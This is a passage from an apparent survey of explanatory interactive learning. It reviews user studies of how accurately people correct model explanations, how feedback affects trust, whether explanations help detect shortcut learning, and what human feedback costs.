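The study also tested how well participants understood the classifier by asking them to predict how it would sort 12 short messages and give reasons. The group with word feedback scored 15.8 out of 24 on average, and the control group scored 10.4. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious link to a topic, the kind a shortcut would involve. However, the group with word feedback could see a display of the classifier's important words during this test, so their score partly reflects their ability to read it. Even with explanations, few people understood that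 the number of messages in each folder also influenced the predictions.

People with better understanding tended to build better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Only one of the two groups saw explanations, and that group could also correct them, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from seeing explanations and how much came from correcting them.

### How accurately people correct an explanation

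Pesenti and colleagues measured the quality of feedback directly, in two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each containing one face, with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found it. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it, and could not change its size. Correct boxes fitted the face exactly, and wrong ones overlapped the correct position by 25% or not at all. The classifier did not exist, so the experiments could not test how a model would have behaved after the corrections.

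The researchers tested whether the order of cases biases people. People who see many errors early might distrust later explanations, and those who see few might stop checking. In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 images in one session, and 60% of the boxes were correct overall. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the model had learned from feedback in between. Depending on the group, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct in the first session. The second session was identical for everyone.

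The order in which participants saw the model's errors hardly affected the quality of their feedback. On average, their boxes covered 75% or 76% of the correct area in every group of the first experiment, and 78% in every group in the second session of the second experiment. Order most clearly affected how closely people followed the model when its box was wrong and the image was difficult. In the first experiment, participants' boxes overlapped the model's by 19% in the group that saw most of the errors early, and by 24% in the other two groups. Early errors may therefore make people slightly less willing to rely on the model. No similar effect appeared between sessions, and Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that the model has been updated.

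Image difficulty mattered far more than the order. In the first experiment, participants covered 88% of the correct area on easy images and 62% on difficult ones. They also made some correct explanations worse. On difficult images with a correct box, the average coverage was 67%, although confirming the box would have given 100%. Participants must have moved the box in at least a third of these cases. In a real XIL system, each such move would train the model away from a good explanation.

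However, people rarely accepted wrong boxes. In the first experiment, half of the wrong boxes overlapped the correct position by 25% and half didn't overlap it at all, so perfect corrections would have overlapped the model's boxes by about 13% on average. People's actual corrections overlapped them by 18% on average.

Because the box had a fixed size, participants could only err by putting it in the wrong place. Ghitu and colleagues found that shifted masks harmed a gradient penalty more than undersized masks did, so 62% coverage on difficult images could affect training. But the six-second limit and the blur probably made the task harder than it needed to be. Marking the irrelevant part of an X-ray, unlike finding a face, takes expertise.

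### Trust in the model

Explanations can change a person's trust in a model even when its predictions stay the same. Teso and Kersting showed this with 17 students from an introductory deep learning course. The students learned to classify 3 by 3 images of black and white pixels as positive if both top corners were white. They then watched three scripted sessions in which a system supposedly learned the same rule. The system made the same predictions in every session, wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two.

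When the system gave no explanations, 6 of the 17 students believed it had learned the correct rule. When its explanations came to highlight the two top corners, 11 believed it. When the explanations never came to highlight the corners, only 2 did. The explanations therefore moved trust in the right direction. But the students knew the rule, and each explanation highlighted just two pixels out of nine, so a wrong one was easy to spot. The students also gave no corrections, so the study did not test how correcting a model affects trust in it.

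*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) describes an experiment with 153 crowdworkers. Each participant reviewed 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly put boxes around faces, with errors in 18 of them. About half corrected the boxes and believed that the system learned from their corrections after every 30 images. The others only said whether each result was right and believed that their answers would go to the researchers.

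The people who corrected boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than those who did not. The effects were small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings and 3.5% of the variation in accuracy estimates. They did not depend on whether the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%, although participants noticed these changes. The researchers suggest that people remember errors better when they have spent effort correcting them.

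The two groups differed in whether they corrected boxes and in whether they expected the system to be updated. The same researchers tested these differences separately in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026). They kept accuracy at 80% and added two groups, people who corrected boxes without expecting an update and people who only judged the results but expected one. Expecting an update had no significant effect on any measure. People who corrected boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse over time, but their trust was not significantly lower, and the difference in their accuracy estimates was of borderline significance.

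Honeycutt and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy in this task, but their results do not support the claim about trust. Two of the experiment's four groups consisted of participants from the 2020 study, so it was not an independent repeat of that study. The evidence that correcting a model lowers trust in it therefore comes mainly from one experiment and is weak.

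Honeycutt and colleagues ran two further experiments with text, one with 144 crowdworkers and one with 94 computer science students. A simple classifier labelled passages as coming from a history or a computer science textbook and showed the five words that had contributed most to each label. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the label and rated the words, and some did both and also chose better words. The type of feedback had no significant effect on participants' trust in the classifier, their estimates of its accuracy or how relevant they found the words. Participants in all groups thought the classifier improved over time, although it never changed.

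The researchers attribute the contrast to how subjective the tasks are. People can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most, but not about whether a face is in the box. In the researchers' view, correcting a box therefore feels like fixing a fault, while choosing words feels like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. They acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly. The tasks also differed in their material and in how informative the explanations were, since a box around a face is closer to an answer than to a reason. The extended image experiment also showed no significant effect on trust, so there may be no contrast in trust to explain.

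These text experiments came close to testing feedback on a real flaw. The researchers had altered the classifier to treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as evidence for history. They analyzed what participants thought of the classifier, but not whether participants replaced these words.

Questionnaires may also miss changes in how people behave. In the first experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, the three groups gave almost identical ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness, between 3.06 and 3.13 out of 7, even though those who had seen most errors early relied on it slightly less.

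### Noticing a shortcut that nobody has mentioned

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people check a model for shortcuts when they do not know what to look for. People in the experiments with faces, by contrast, knew what a correct box looked like.

They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. For some networks, they added a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then confirmed that these networks used the shortcut by adding it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. The prediction had to switch to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time for these networks, and less than 10% of the time for the normal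 networks used as a comparison.

The attribution maps showed visible shortcuts fairly well but also falsely indicated shortcuts in networks that didn't use them. On hand X-rays with a tag, the input-gradient maps of networks that relied on the tag had an average similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map highlighting only the tag (1 means identical). The average was 0.56 for networks that ignored the tag, so a person would have trouble telling the two kinds of network apart from such maps. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the maps of networks that relied on it had a similarity of only 0.21 to the corresponding ideal map.

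Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants were told beforehand that the model might rely on a shortcut. The table gives median ratings. SmoothGrad produces attribution maps, TCAV scores how strongly a class depends on named concepts, and influence functions here identify the training images that mattered most.

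| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, because the median rating of the shortcut model never fell below the neutral 3. With a warning, only people who saw TCAV scores rejected it. This standard is strict, because even without a warning, people rated the shortcut model 3 if they saw any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 if they saw none. People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV also rated it a point lower than the normal model, so these explanations made them more cautious about the shortcut model in particular. People who saw influence functions rated both models the same, which suggests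 that they became more doubtful in general but didn't detect the shortcut.

Even a clear rejection of the model would not be enough for XIL, because a person who suspects a problem still has to identify the shortcut before marking it. TCAV has a further limitation, because someone must choose the concepts to test. If nobody thinks to test for a hospital tag, the scores for other concepts do not reveal that the model uses it.

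Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations often contain information about unknown shortcuts, even if people cannot see it. They first criticised the similarity scores used by Adebayo and colleagues. On simple artificial images, one of these scores was 0.991 for perfect attribution maps and 0.996 for random noise, so it did not distinguish a useful explainer from a useless one.

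Their alternative replaces the person with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether the network uses a shortcut. For each of three shortcuts (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. On images of simple shapes, the classifier reached 72% to 83% with attribution maps and 80% to 89% with influential training images. For the square, accuracy with attribution maps was 84% even on images without it, provided they belonged to the class associated with the square in training.

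This shows that explanations can differ in consistent ways that a person might overlook. But the classifier was trained on explanations from 70 networks with the same shortcut, so the result does not show that anyone could use explanations to find an unknown one. Cardozo and colleagues also had no human participants, so their conclusion that people often cannot perceive the information relies on other work.

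People may not study explanations closely. In the experiment in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some participants took less than two seconds over their final decision, and participants missed an attention test in the AI's explanations. The researchers concluded that they had hidden the test too well. The fastest decisions were correct 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took over 20 seconds, so a quick decision is not necessarily careless. But people who can see at a glance that an answer is right have little reason to examine the explanation, and a shortcut is hardest to notice when the answer is right.

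A convincing explanation can also make errors harder to find. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged answers from language models. The explanations they rated most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer were generated separately and played no part in producing that answer. The more an explanation persuaded people that an answer was correct, the worse they became at detecting wrong answers. These results concern wrong answers, not shortcuts, but they are a reason not to use helpfulness ratings as evidence that people can find a model's flaws.

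Recent methods therefore automate the search for possible shortcuts. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a program that looks for recurring concepts in explanations of sound classifiers. In tests with planted shortcuts, four classifiers learned the shortcut, and the program clearly described the sound responsible in three of them. In the fourth, the shortcut was wind, but the program reported a continuous sound. It reported no shortcuts in classifiers that had none.

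*UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers by their behaviour. Suppose a director's name usually appears in positive film reviews. The method checks whether the classifier calls negative reviews positive more often when they mention the director. If it does, the method tests the name further with altered texts. The screening needs some training examples in which the cue and the label disagree, and the digits with grey squares would have provided none.

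With such tools, a person would judge a short list of candidates instead of searching through explanations for something unexpected. Neither test included people, so how well they would judge the candidates is unknown.

### The cost of feedback

Published completion times give a rough idea of how long feedback takes. In the 2026 experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, participants needed about 11 minutes for 90 images of faces, or 7 seconds per image. Crowdworkers took 19 minutes and students 24 minutes for the 45 textbook passages, or 25 and 32 seconds per passage. These figures include instructions, pauses and questionnaires, and combine people who corrected explanations with people who only judged answers.

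*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) describes a more demanding task. Crowdworkers rated a prediction and its explanation, then marked the features whose relevance was wrong in the explanation. They received £3 for 30 cases, which the researchers expected to take 25 minutes, or 10 pence and 50 seconds per case. At that rate, 50 corrections would take about 42 minutes and cost £5, while corrections for all 60,000 DecoyMNIST training images would take more than 800 hours and cost £6,000. RRR needed only a few dozen masks on those images, so marking time need not be an obstacle. But ticking features on a list is easier than outlining a region by hand, and a radiologist's time costs far more than a crowdworker's.

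Disagreement between annotators adds work. FIND, for example, used majority votes among ten people, which multiplied the work by ten. Voting also helps only if people make different mistakes, so it won't catch a shortcut that most of them overlook. The studies with faces do not show how often annotators disagree, because Pesenti and colleagues compared each person's box with the correct one, not with other people's boxes.

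None of these studies tests whether people mark wrong reasons more accurately than right ones, though researchers often assume it and Friedrich and colleagues give a plausible argument for it. If true, it would favour penalty methods over reward methods. Pesenti and colleagues found better feedback on correct boxes than on wrong ones (80% coverage against 69% in the first experiment), but that compares confirming an explanation with correcting it. A participant could get a perfect score on a correct box with one click, while a wrong box required finding the face and placing the box exactly.

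EluciDebug's users readily gave both kinds of feedback, adding about 35 words that they considered relevant and removing 7 of the classifier's 10 initial words. This shows that people are willing to name right reasons, at least when a reason is a single word, but the developers did not compare the quality of the two kinds of feedback. A direct test would have some people mark the relevant part of each image and others mark the irrelevant part, with equal time and no model explanation to start from. Training the same network on each set of masks would then show whether any difference in the masks' accuracy affects the model.
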